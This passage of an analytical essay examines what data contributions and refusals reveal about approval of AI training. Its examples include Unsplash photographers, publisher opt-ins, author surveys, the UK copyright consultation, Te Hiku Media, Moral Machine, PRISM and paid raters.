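Few photographers left altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5% of the accounts in the dataset had disappeared from the site, against 3.8% in the comparison group, a barely detectable gap. Pictures in the dataset were deleted less often than other pictures (7% against 9%). So photographers mainly reacted by contributing less in future, and few tried to take back what they had already given.

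The 37% figure may be too high. The photographers in the dataset had been more than twice as active as the comparison group, because someone with many eligible pictures was more likely to have one chosen. Suppose one group uploads three pictures a month and the other uploads one, and both lose interest and halve their uploads. The first group's uploads fall by 1.5 pictures a month and the second's by 0.5, so the method would attribute a drop of one picture a month to the dataset even if none of the photographers had heard of it.

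Peukert and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the gap between the groups was stable for 18 months before the release, and that the results were similar when photographers with large collections were given less weight. A model that compares proportions instead of amounts also gave broadly similar results, though it was sensitive to the most prolific users. The result for photographers with a single picture is probably the most reassuring. The problem hardly arises for them because they had been about as active as the comparison group, which uploaded 1.3 pictures a month. Their uploads still fell by 22%.

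### What the photographers were reacting to

Peukert and colleagues also counted Instagram uploads for 1,084 of the photographers. Those in the dataset uploaded about half a picture less per month to Unsplash, but their Instagram uploads did not change, so they had apparently not lost interest in photography or in sharing it. The check is rough because it covers only each person's 20 most recent Instagram posts.

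It is less clear whether photographers knew their own pictures were in the dataset. Unsplash announced the release on its blog and in a newsletter that users received by default, so many people probably knew about the programme. Peukert and colleagues infer that photographers also knew about their own pictures, because those with several in the dataset reacted more strongly. But those photographers were also the most active, so a general loss of interest could explain some of the difference.

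Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* points out that nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. The online comments that Peukert and colleagues collected were mostly hostile, and many commenters complained that Unsplash was giving photographers' work away and making it harder to earn a living. Photographers who advertised that they were available for hire cut their uploads by about 1.6 pictures a month, compared with 0.7 for the others. Photographers in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a later scheme that pays contributors and forbids AI training. This could mean that they objected to the training, that they wanted to be paid, or only that busy photographers tend to join paid schemes.

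Lack of payment cannot be the whole explanation, because all of these photographers had already agreed to free commercial use. Unsplash released a second dataset at the same time. It covered the whole site, including the comparison group's pictures, but was open only to approved, non-commercial researchers. In the Instagram sample, the comparison group did not cut its Unsplash uploads relative to Instagram. So commercial AI training seems to have bothered people in a way that other free uses did not.

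The expected use of the photographs may have mattered too. The estimated fall in uploads was 34% until August 2022 and 49% afterwards, when image generators anyone could run became available. In 2020 a photographer might have imagined her landscapes improving a search engine, but two years later she could see software producing landscapes. The dataset could serve either purpose, so the larger fall is evidence about what photographers feared rather than about a use they had been offered.

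The release also changed who was contributing. New uploads from photographers in the dataset became about 5% more similar to the site's existing pictures, relative to the comparison group's, mainly because a different mix of people was uploading. Individual photographers changed their subjects very little. Anyone who judged opinion by the people still uploading in 2023 would have missed many of those who had reacted most strongly.

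### Authors with a licence to sign

Cambridge University Press asked its authors before licensing their books to AI companies. In an interview with Authors Alliance, *AI Licensing* (2025), Ben Denne, who runs the Press's academic books, explains that the Press thought its existing contracts probably already allowed this. It asked anyway because nobody had foreseen the technology when the authors signed their contracts. By January 2025, it had contacted some 17,000 authors, and the majority had opted in.

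Cambridge University Press has not given an exact acceptance rate. UKSG's *CUP asks authors for AI permission* reports the Press's managing director as saying that only a small minority declined. A majority accepted, but an unknown number never replied, and the Press does not treat silence as agreement.

Authors receive 20% of the net revenue from licences. If a deal brought in $5 million and the Press divided it equally among 10,000 books, each book would earn $500 and its author $100. Few academics would sign for $100 alone, so many of those who accepted probably wanted people to find and cite their work. Denne calls attribution a "red line" in talks with AI companies.

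These authors knew the price formula but not the buyer, since the Press had not announced any deals when Denne spoke in March 2025. Their agreement therefore shows trust in the Press's judgment more than approval of any particular AI system. The agreement would also be hard to take back, since the company keeps the models it has trained even after the licence ends and it destroys its copy of the books. Denne expects most training licences to last two to five years.

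The number of licensed books is a poor guide to the number of willing authors. If a book has several authors, all of them must agree, and Denne says a sizeable number of books are stuck because only some of their authors agreed. In an essay collection, however, the editor's agreement covers contributors whom the Press never asks.

The Press has an opt-in system for old books and an opt-out system for new ones, whose contracts include an AI clause that the Press removes if an author objects. If it published the opt-in and opt-out rates, observers could roughly apply Goldin and Reck's method.

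At some other publishers, authors don't decide whether their work is licensed. The University of Edinburgh's library says that Taylor & Francis, Wiley and Oxford University Press have made multi-million-pound deals and did not need authors' consent, because they own the copyright. A book's inclusion in one of those deals therefore doesn't show whether its author approves.

### Refusing the use and refusing the price

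An author who turns down $100 might accept $5,000 or might refuse any sum. The best evidence for telling these cases apart comes from *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (2025), for which Liang, Barrington and colleagues surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors in late 2024. They asked whether members would let AI companies train on their existing works and, if so, for what minimum payment. Seventy-nine percent would not allow it for any payment.

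Combining the answers gives a rough estimate of how many authors would agree at each price:

| Offer per existing work | Would agree |
|---|---|
| No payment | About 5% |
| Just under $1,000 | About 13% |
| $10,000 | About 19% |
| Any amount | 21% |

A better price could therefore persuade about 16% of these authors, but almost five times as many rejected the use itself. Opposition to training on their future works was nearly as high (77%). Liang and colleagues argue that purely commercial opposition would have been weaker for older works, and they conclude that the authors have both economic and ethical concerns.

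People who refuse at any price may still have financial reasons. Seventy percent of the authors thought it at least possible that AI would replace or substantially reduce their current income from writing or illustrating. A children's illustrator who expects a system to take her future commissions might reject $10,000 because it would not cover the loss, even if she has no objection to machine-made pictures. The answers were also hypothetical, and people who care strongly about AI may have been more likely to take part.

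Academic authors gave more mixed answers. In late 2024, MIT Press surveyed about 6,000 of its authors and received over 850 replies. *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50% supported licensing or were open to it under certain conditions, and about 10% were undecided. Only 3% supported training without consent, payment or credit, and another 3% would accept training without consent or payment if they were credited.

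Some authors objected to the use itself, writing that chatbots make things up, consume too much water, or strip the nuance from arguments. One objection is specific to research, because an ethics committee may have approved a study on conditions that nobody can impose on a model's output. Other authors objected to the terms, and a few wanted hundreds of thousands of dollars per book. The 50% also included people who disliked the practice but thought it was inevitable and wanted to be paid. Their willingness to license reflects resignation, much like that of the Instagram users who saw no point in opting out.

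While 79% of the Australian authors would refuse at any price, Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that about 81% of 13,574 British writers would welcome a collective licence for AI. The British survey came from the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for writers. The two groups may differ, but the same novelist could also give both answers. She might refuse a company that asked for her book, but want a licence that pays her if companies are going to use it regardless. In the British survey, 77% did not know whether anyone had already trained AI on their work.

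Authors' answers also depend on what the system will do. In the Authors Guild's *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation*, 38% of American respondents would license their work if they could control its use in the system's outputs and received extra payment for any substantial, identifiable use. Such an author may accept a model that learns grammar from her thriller but not one that writes a sequel to it. When the New Zealand Society of Authors asked about a training licence or a levy on AI output, 30% were in favour, 34% were against and 36% were unsure, so many authors seem to have no settled view that their behaviour could reveal.

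### What the UK copyright consultation measured

Between December 2024 and February 2025 the British government asked for views on changing copyright law. Its preferred option would have let AI developers train on copyright works unless the rights holder opted out. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it received 10,112 responses through its online survey, which divided as follows:

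| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training unless the rights holder opts out | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

These percentages describe only the people and organisations who chose to respond. In a country of a million people, for example, 10% might want compulsory licences and 90% might prefer an opt-out. If one in 100 supporters of licences responded, and one in 10,000 supporters of the opt-out, the government would receive 1,000 responses for licences and 90 for the opt-out. About 92% of responses would favour licences, although 90% of the population prefers an opt-out.

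The British government did not survey the public alongside the consultation, so the gap between respondents' views and the public's is unknown. The government acknowledges that the result partly reflects the large response from creators and the creative industries. Most respondents from that sector wanted licences in all cases, while most from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions.

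Campaign groups supplied template letters, and more than 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 responses, including those sent by email, were based on templates. The majority for licences did not depend on these, because even if 3,000 of the online responses were templates that all supported licences, 83% of the rest would have supported them too. Templates also make responding easier without making anyone agree, so these responses are still some evidence of their senders' opinions.

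The 3% figure does not distinguish between opponents who wanted more control and those who wanted less. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that many creators thought an opt-out would be impractical and that the exception would undermine the value of their work. Some AI developers and researchers disliked the proposal because it was stricter than the rules in other countries.

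The 88% voted for a licensing rule, not for an end to AI training. Such a rule allows training with permission, usually for a fee, so a publisher that hopes to sell its archive and a poet who would never sell could both support it. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Generative AI* illustrates the publisher's position. Cambridge supports AI innovation and responsible licensing but warned the government about the risks of an opt-out.

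In March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out scheme was no longer its preferred option. Its reasons included the strong views expressed in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. It did not adopt compulsory licensing, and it plans to gather more evidence.

The consultation's respondents were self-selected, so it would be a mistake to report that 88% of British people want compulsory licences, but their answers can still reasonably influence a decision like this. Creators own the works, so their refusal matters in a way that a stranger's enthusiasm for using the works does not. The consultation was also good at revealing practical problems, such as whether an illustrator could make an opt-out work.

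### Te Hiku Media and the companies it turned down

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, collected 300 hours of speech in ten days and turned down outside companies that wanted its data. The contributions and refusals suggest that the community considered Te Hiku's use of the data legitimate and the companies' use illegitimate, though the two uses had more in common than this contrast implies.

Te Hiku had recorded Māori-speaking elders for decades. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of archive audio but found transcribing it by hand slow and expensive, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. It used public funding to build a tool with a local technology company that transcribes Māori speech automatically. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that large technology companies then tried to buy the rights to the data.

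The companies were presumably interested in speech technology, which Te Hiku also wanted and had already built. Te Hiku's stated reasons for refusing were about who would own and sell the result, so the refusals were not votes against speech recognition. Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku said that the people who had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation now wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service". McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty* describes a talk in which his colleague Keoni Mahelona made the same complaint.

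At least three things besides the application differed between Te Hiku's project and the companies' offers:

- Ownership. Te Hiku belongs collectively to five tribes of the far north, while a company that bought the rights would answer to its shareholders.
- Benefit. Te Hiku wanted more people to speak Māori, and a company could charge Māori people for the finished service.
- Trust. Speakers had known Te Hiku since 1990 and had reason to be wary of outsiders.

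These factors all changed at once, so only offers that varied them separately would show which mattered most. A company might promise free tools for every Māori speaker but keep the data, or it might let the tribes keep the data but charge them for the tools. If Te Hiku rejected the first offer and accepted the second, ownership would matter more to it than benefit.

In 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ announced that it would share recordings to help develop Te Hiku's tools. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions, which forbid any financial gain from access to the recordings and any reuse beyond what the parties agreed. RNZ is outside the tribes, and it contributed to the same application on terms that ruled out profit. This fits the explanation that profit was a large part of the problem, although RNZ was supplying data rather than asking for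 it.

The companies might have failed even if they had offered more money. Kukutai notes that the Māori language is legally a taonga, or treasure, that belongs to the Māori people. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika* describes Te Hiku's approach in terms of kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. A guardian looks after something for other people and may not feel entitled to sell it at any price. The additive model of contribution, in which a large enough payment outweighs any objection, therefore doesn't describe a guardian well.

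Te Hiku, not the individual speakers, refused the companies. Some of the people who read sentences into the app might have sold their own recordings if asked, and others might have been angrier than Jones. Whether an organisation may decide for them is a question of collective consent. The refusal shows the position of a trusted community body, and the 300 hours of recordings show that many speakers were willing to give it their voices.

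### Withholding data to get better terms

People sometimes withhold something they would gladly supply on other terms. A nurse who strikes for higher pay does not usually think hospitals should close. Similarly, people in a data strike stop supplying data to a company, or delete what they can, to make it change its behaviour. They might want payment, credit, a limit on use or a say in decisions.

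When creators strike, their refusal alone is a poor guide to whether they find the AI application legitimate. Suppose 2,000 illustrators remove their portfolios from a site that trains an image generator. If they return when the site offers royalties, they objected mainly to the price. If they return only when the generator stops imitating living artists, they objected to part of the use. Some may never return. The walkout looks the same in each case, so an observer needs to know what the illustrators demanded and what they did after a concession.

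Bargaining can also affect what people say in surveys and consultations. An author who would accept $5,000 has some reason to tell a researcher that she would never sell, if she expects the results to influence a negotiation or a law. Some of the Australian refusals could be answers like this. Website owners can bargain too, by blocking crawlers in the hope of selling a licence.

A low number of refusals does not show that few people object. Suppose better terms would be worth £200 to each photographer on a site, and withholding pictures for a year would lose each of them £50 in commissions. If one photographer's withdrawal raises the chance of winning those terms by one in 10,000, she can expect to gain only 2p, so she keeps uploading however much she dislikes the training. If an association could get 5,000 photographers to withdraw together, and this gave them an even chance of success,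 each could expect to gain £100, which is more than the £50 she would lose. She would still do better to let the others withdraw without her, so associations need loyalty or rules, as well as a good cause, to get members to take part.

A platform loses little when only a few of its contributors react to an AI release. Peukert and colleagues estimate that Unsplash lost about 19,000 pictures over three years because of its dataset release, or 1% of its 2020 stock, because only about 4% of its photographers had pictures in the dataset. Releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39%, under the strong assumption that all photographers would have reacted as the included ones did.

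Data strikers have less power than most striking workers. A factory stops when its workers leave, but a developer keeps the pictures it has already copied and the models it has already trained. A data strike threatens only the supply of new material, so it is more effective where data go out of date quickly. News reporters may have more leverage than landscape photographers, even if both object equally.

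Refusal rates partly measure how well people are organised. British creators had trade bodies to write template letters and publishers to lobby for them, and Māori speakers had a broadcaster that could refuse on their behalf. People who post holiday pictures or answer questions on forums usually have nothing similar. Organisations can also misrepresent the people they speak for. *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that while many authors were suing AI companies, Authors Alliance, which represents authors who write for the public benefit, argued that American copyright law already permits most training. One writers' group could refuse in a novelist's name while another told the government that AI companies didn't need her permission.

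## Crowdsourced preference studies and paid rating

Trade bodies and broadcasters can misrepresent the people they speak for, so researchers often question individuals directly. In a crowdsourced preference study, many people say how an AI system should behave, and developers can use the answers to train or choose a model. Researchers usually analyse what people answered, but not who chose to answer. Someone who ignores the invitation or leaves halfway through may object to the project itself, and that objection does not appear in the results.

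### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, visitors saw 13 pairs of outcomes, one pair at a time, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

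The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

Visitors to the Moral Machine were volunteers who had come across a popular website. Awad and colleagues compared national samples ranging from 101 to 448,125 people. They acknowledge that the sample is self-selected and probably resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who would buy self-driving cars early. They defend it by noting that countries with similar cultures gave similar answers. A country's distance from the United States in Moral Machine answers had a correlation of 0.49 with its cultural distance from the United States in the World Values Survey.

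This is decent evidence that the website measured real differences between countries, but weaker evidence of what people in each country think. Young, technically minded volunteers from Japan and the United States could differ from each other much as their countries do, while both groups differ from older people in their own countries.

The two-outcome format also gave visitors no way to say that they thought it wrong to choose victims by sex or wealth. Visitors who held that view could pick an outcome anyway or close the page, and closing the page added nothing to the 39.61 million decisions.

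### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much people's answers changed when they had the option to treat everyone equally. They randomly assigned 2,352 people from the US and the UK to two groups and asked about one factor at a time. On gender, for example, the first group had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% chose to save women. The second group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

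Both results can be accurate. A person may slightly prefer saving women and still not want anyone to build that preference into a car, and a forced choice records only the preference. Bigman and Gray suggest imagining a version that made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal racial bias, but they would not show that people wanted cars to act on it.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and others on the Moral Machine team dispute how much Bigman and Gray's first study proved. They point out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, equal treatment, which made that option sound kinder. When Bigman and Gray used less flattering wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions. Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who wanted cars to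 ignore age could have ignored it when choosing, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

They also had unpublished data. After 13 decisions, visitors who agreed to help explain their choices could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The three methods compare as follows:

| Factor | Moral Machine choices | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option | Most common slider position |
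|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Weak preference for saving women | 97.9% chose equality (92.6% with the second wording) | Equality |
| Age | Strong preference for saving the young | About 80% chose equality | Saving the young |
| Social status | Preference for saving high-status people | Most chose equality (84.7% with the second wording) | Equality |

The two teams' evidence conflicts mainly over age. The sliders can't settle the conflict neutrally, because each one started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on earlier choices. The analysis covers 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, but only about a third of them moved the least-adjusted slider. The sliders also reached only people who had already made 13 forced choices and volunteered to say more, which excluded anyone who had left because they found the choices repugnant.

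Bigman and Gray's samples have gaps too. The researchers excluded 647 of 2,999 people (22%) from their main study for failing attention checks. This is good practice, but people who dislike a question may be more likely to answer carelessly and so be excluded.

A further criticism would apply even if everyone had taken part. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall objects that the respondents endorsed some unethical choices, such as saving dogs ahead of criminals.

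### Weighting the people who took part

Statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Suppose a developer invites 1,000 people to say whether a chatbot should give advice about welfare benefits. Group A makes up 80% of the public, and 30% of its invitees take part. Group B makes up 20%, and only 5% of its invitees do.

| | Group A | Group B |
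|---|---|---|
| Invited | 800 | 200 |
| Took part | 240 | 10 |
| Share of participants | 96% | 4% |
| Weight for each participant | 0.83 | 5 |
| Participants who approve | 70% | 60% |
| Refusers who approve (unknown to the developer) | 70% | 20% |

Each group's weight is its share of the public divided by its share of the participants, so B's weight is 20% ÷ 4% = 5. B's ten participants now count as 50 people out of 250, which matches B's share of the public, but approval only falls from 69.6% to 68%. The true figure for all 1,000 people is 60.4%. Weighting misses most of the difference because it treats people who refused as if they thought like the participants from their own group, whereas most of B's refusers disapprove.

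Weighting also makes the estimate less stable. If one of B's ten participants changed her mind, the weighted result would move by two percentage points. Without assumptions about the 750 people who refused, the developer could conclude only that approval lies between 17% and 92%.

The difference between the participation rates may be more informative than the ten answers. B's members might be busier or might distrust the developer. If they take part in a public transport survey of the same length and pay as often as A's members do, distrust becomes the more likely explanation. The developer could also ask an independent researcher to contact a random sample of B's refusers and offer them a higher payment to answer a single question. If 40 answered and eight approved, the estimate for all of B would fall from 60% to 22%.

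Researchers can't calculate a response rate if they don't know how many people received the invitation. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) recruited people through mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, and encouraged them to pass the link on. Of the 212 members of the public in the analysis, 90% opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted works without explicit consent. People who dislike AI companies may have been especially keen to answer, and there is no response rate to show how much this may have skewed the result.

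### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded much more about their participants. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. For Britain and the United States, they set a minimum of 300 people each and matched the samples to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity. They recruited the rest through 33 national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate.

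Participants described themselves and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model. They then held six conversations with chatbots, of which two were about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation. Participants rated 21 models in 8,011 conversations.

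The models' rankings depended on who was rating them and the topic of conversation. One model, mistral-7b, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite against three others.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited the American sample less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better than representative ones for the sample as a whole but worse for non-white people, so a selection effect can harm a minority while improving the average. The simulation could cover only characteristics that varied among the participants, so it could not include a panel of people who refused to take part.

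Participants also chose their own topics, which adds a second kind of selection. Older people discussed elections more than younger people, and women discussed gender more than men did. A developer that used these ratings to train a model to discuss elections would rely disproportionately on older people's judgment, even if the full sample had the right mix of ages.

If all 1,500 participants had held six conversations, there would be 9,000; the published total is about 11% lower. Some participants dropped out or miscounted, and some had technical problems. For the overall ranking, Kirk and colleagues used only the 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation, leaving out 17% of those recruited.

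The absence of people who never joined is a larger gap. Everyone in PRISM spoke English, did paid online studies and was willing to spend over an hour with chatbots. Matching the sample to the census cannot correct for this, because there are no answers to weight from people who refuse all such work.

Many participants supplied data about their values without thinking it especially important for a model to share them. Participants rated how important it was for a model to have various qualities, from 0 to 100. Being factual, fluent and helpful each averaged between 86 and 89, while reflecting their own values averaged only 54, with wide disagreement.

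Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on the answers. They published the dataset for other researchers and developers to use.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a model on principles from the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults who resembled the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants wrote principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions through Polis, an online tool where people can agree, disagree or pass. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

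The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles that guides a model's training. About half of its ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written. The researchers then trained one model on each document. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and was about as good at language and mathematics as the other model.

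Asking people which principles they want is a more direct route from public opinion to a trained model than counting contributions could be. Participants could also press "pass" to skip a question without leaving, which the Moral Machine did not allow. But they were invited on the premise that Anthropic would build a chatbot. Someone who thought it should not could propose strict principles or decline to take part, and if she declined, her place would go to someone else of similar age, income and region. The finished sample would therefore look equally representative whether one person in 20 or ten in 20 had refused for that reason.

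### Why a paid rating is not a vote

PRISM's participants received money for their own opinions, whereas many commercial raters apply a developer's instructions about which answers are better. A rater who prefers blunt advice may mark the gentler answer as better because the guidelines require it. Her rating is then weak evidence of her own values, and her decision to take the job is weak evidence of what she thinks of the chatbot.

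*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human judgments about chatbot answers, states that all its annotators agreed to the use of their data for training models. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, hired the annotators and obtained their agreement. This is a proper safeguard, and it may well make the use of the data permissible. However, the 100% consent rate provides no evidence about opinion, because anyone who refused would not have become an annotator. The number of people who turned the work down after learning its purpose would be informative.

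Crowdworkers often do not learn what their tasks are for. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes how crowdwork platforms keep costs down by giving workers minimal context and little or no training. It adds that the platforms do not usually disclose what kinds of task they host or how common each kind is. In a first-person account for Tech Policy Press, a data worker describes discovering a connection between past tasks and Vantor, a company that supports US government missions with satellite-based intelligence. The worker would not knowingly have worked for the military or the Department of Homeland Security, and still does not know what the tasks were for.

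Dependence on the money weakens the evidence further. CWA, an American union, surveyed US data workers and found that 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. More than half were concerned about AI's contribution to surveillance. A union has an interest in publicising such worries, and workers who hold them may have been more willing to answer. But the respondents were all doing the work, and those who believed they were training their own replacements probably carried on because they needed the wages.

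### Reluctant data contributors

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, use the term "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw her data from AI training if she had enough information and a real choice. They interviewed 12 people, including data workers and activists, whom they recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists. The interviews therefore show how reluctance can arise but not how common it is. Three of the interviewees, all under pseudonyms, had done paid work:

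- Katie labelled data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. She did not realise that her work could serve purposes she disagreed with until a task required her to tag photographs of border crossings. She stopped, and later became a campaigner for data workers' rights.
- Fiona moderated content for a company that had told her the job might be slightly challenging. Much of what she saw was graphic video of the war in her home country. She also did not realise that her work was training an AI system.
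- Falen used her clinical expertise to annotate sessions for a mental health company. She knew the purpose and was glad to help. If a session was too distressing, she could refuse it and receive another.

Before the border photographs, Katie's work history would have looked like an enthusiastic supporter's. Her decision to stop is much better evidence of her opinion than all the tasks she had completed, because by then she had thought about the purpose and was giving up money. As with other refusals, though, she could have been objecting to whoever ordered the task and not to its purpose.

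Consent documents may do little to inform workers about what they are agreeing to. Katie said that some were very long and that most workers skipped them because "time is money". When a platform pays by the task, time spent reading lowers a worker's hourly wage, so the people who most need the money have the strongest reason not to read.

Falen's arrangement produces more useful records because she could decline one session and keep her job. She declined out of distress, but an employer could use the same arrangement to let people decline particular purposes. If many annotators then labelled therapy sessions for a training tool but declined the same sessions for an insurer's risk model, their need for the job could not explain the difference.

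### The pay people demand for objectionable work

Pay can also help measure objections. If people would label photographs to train one system for £10 an hour but want £14 to do the same work for another, the extra £4 roughly measures how much more they object to the second system. In the additive model of contribution, the £4 offsets their lower approval. No experiment seems to have measured this for AI training, but economists have measured it for other work.

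*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) reports an experiment with small laboratory labour markets. Workers stated the lowest wage they would accept, and these demands determined the market wage. In the "immoral" version of the job, workers had to make a dishonest statement and take an action that reduced donations to good causes. The neutral version was almost the same but without the dishonesty or harm. Wages were persistently higher for the immoral job, and the people who got it tended to be those who had shown less aversion to acting immorally in a separate test.

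In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of jobs, so a worker who refused was replaced and prevented no harm. Morally motivated workers still held back from the immoral job, which suggests that they wanted no part in it, whether or not their refusal changed the outcome. Such refusals are quite close to a judgment about the work itself. However, the researchers disclosed who had taken which job, so some of the extra pay may have compensated for embarrassment, which an anonymous rater working at home would have less reason to feel.

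Asking raters individually what pay they would require can reveal objections that the market wage does not show. Suppose ten raters would each label street photographs for £10 an hour to train a system that finds potholes. For a system that tracks pedestrians, five would still accept £10, three would want £14 and two would refuse at any wage. A developer that needs six raters for the pedestrian system must offer £14. If it needs only five, it can pay £10 for either system, and the wage does not show that half the raters object to the second.

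The five who take the job also differ from the other five in their opinions about tracking. If the developer asks them which uses of the system are too intrusive, it will hear mostly from people who are relaxed about tracking. Weighting the answers by age or sex would not correct this unless those traits also predicted who objected. Still, such workers are not necessarily callous. In Schneider and colleagues' second experiment, workers could spend their own money to reduce the harm their job caused. They did so more often than workers in a "moral" job spent theirs to increase its benefits. The researchers are unsure why, though higher wages may have made generosity easier.

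The pay people ask for also depends on who employs them. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people online for short jobs and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. In one of two experiments, those who were told asked for 44% less for the same job. The information was about the employer, not the purpose of the work, so an AI developer with a good reputation might cheaply recruit raters for an application they would refuse to work on for anyone else. An experiment on AI applications would therefore have to keep the employer the same and ask for each person's minimum wage in private.

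Some workers may object by doing worse work instead of asking for more pay. In an online survey experiment, *Labor as Capital* told some workers that employers might use surveillance data to train AI models. They became less willing to document their work and more likely to say they would evade monitoring. The workers only reported what they would do, and they were not professional raters. But a rater who cannot afford to refuse a task could respond similarly by clicking through it with as little thought as possible. The developer would record her as a contributor and might blame her poor ratings on carelessness.

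## Using participation data to decide what an AI system should value

Suppose an organisation kept much better records than most developers do now, and knew who had agreed to contribute to an AI system, who had refused and roughly why. It would still have to decide how to use this information. It could stop the application if enough people refused, count the contribution rate as one consideration among several, or investigate further if the rate was surprising.

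### A veto, a weight or a prompt

Under a veto, the organisation drops an application if too many people refuse to contribute. This goes further than an individual refusal, which normally keeps only that person's data out. A veto requires a threshold set in advance, a defined population, people who know they have a choice, and somebody with the power to stop the project.

A veto can protect people who would lose an ordinary vote, but it can also harm others. *Health data social licence* (Burt, Cumyn and colleagues, 2024) describes a Canadian project in which participants held up fingers to show how far they supported each use of health data, and a single fist meant there was no consensus. The participants did not reach consensus on letting companies use health data. If their rule had been binding, one person could have blocked a diagnostic tool that everyone else wanted and that patients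 needed.

Treating willingness to contribute as a weight lets mild reluctance count against a project without blocking it. This requires comparable contribution rates and an exchange rate between willingness and other goods, which can't be derived from the contribution rates themselves. Suppose a health service has money for only one of two AI projects. The first would save 100 hours of nursing time a week, and 50% of patients agreed to contribute their records. The second would save 90 hours, and 70% agreed. If each percentage point is worth an hour, the second project scores higher, 160 to 150. If a point is worth a quarter of an hour, the first scores higher, 112.5 to 107.5.

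The main argument against weighting by participation rate is that the rate may include people who would object if they could. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed a woman, Maddie, who realised her public research blogs had become training data and felt she had no say. A weight based on whose data a developer holds would count her as a supporter.

Participation data can prompt an investigation before anyone knows how to interpret the refusals. This use needs only a rough idea of what participation rate to expect, a budget for finding out why it changed, and someone required to publish an answer. When national opt-outs from NHS data sharing nearly doubled in June 2021, officials had good reason to ask what had gone wrong, whatever the patients' motives were.

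An organisation that treats a high refusal rate as a prompt to investigate can still investigate indefinitely and change nothing. The prompt also fails when people do not know they can refuse, because the refusal rate may then be too low to trigger an investigation. A deadline for responding would help with the first problem, and routine checks that people know they can refuse would help with the second.

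Participation data is easiest to justify as a prompt, given the evidence that usually exists. Using it as a veto is most defensible when a community holds the training data collectively, as Te Hiku Media does for Māori speech. Using it as a weight requires the most precise measurement, so that is probably the hardest use to justify.

### What a high contribution rate leaves undecided

Agreeing to training doesn't settle most questions about how a system should behave, such as whether a medical chatbot should volunteer a grim prognosis. Pistilli and Trevelin add that a person's agreement becomes less connected to a model's output as developers train the model further, which they call "representational drift". Even if a contributor knew exactly how the system behaved when she agreed, her agreement would be poor evidence that she approves of next year's version.

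A developer could test one such choice by asking for contributions to two versions of the chatbot. But specifying a chatbot's values involves many choices, and it is much easier to ask people about them directly, as Collective Constitutional AI did.

People who withhold their data may still be affected by the system. *The ‘DPIA+’*, an article on British data protection and equality law, notes that some patient groups may opt out more often than others, leaving analysts with too little data about them. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a hospital's patients, and half of its members refuse while everyone else agrees. The group's share of the training data falls to about 5%, but its members are still 10% of the people the system will assess.

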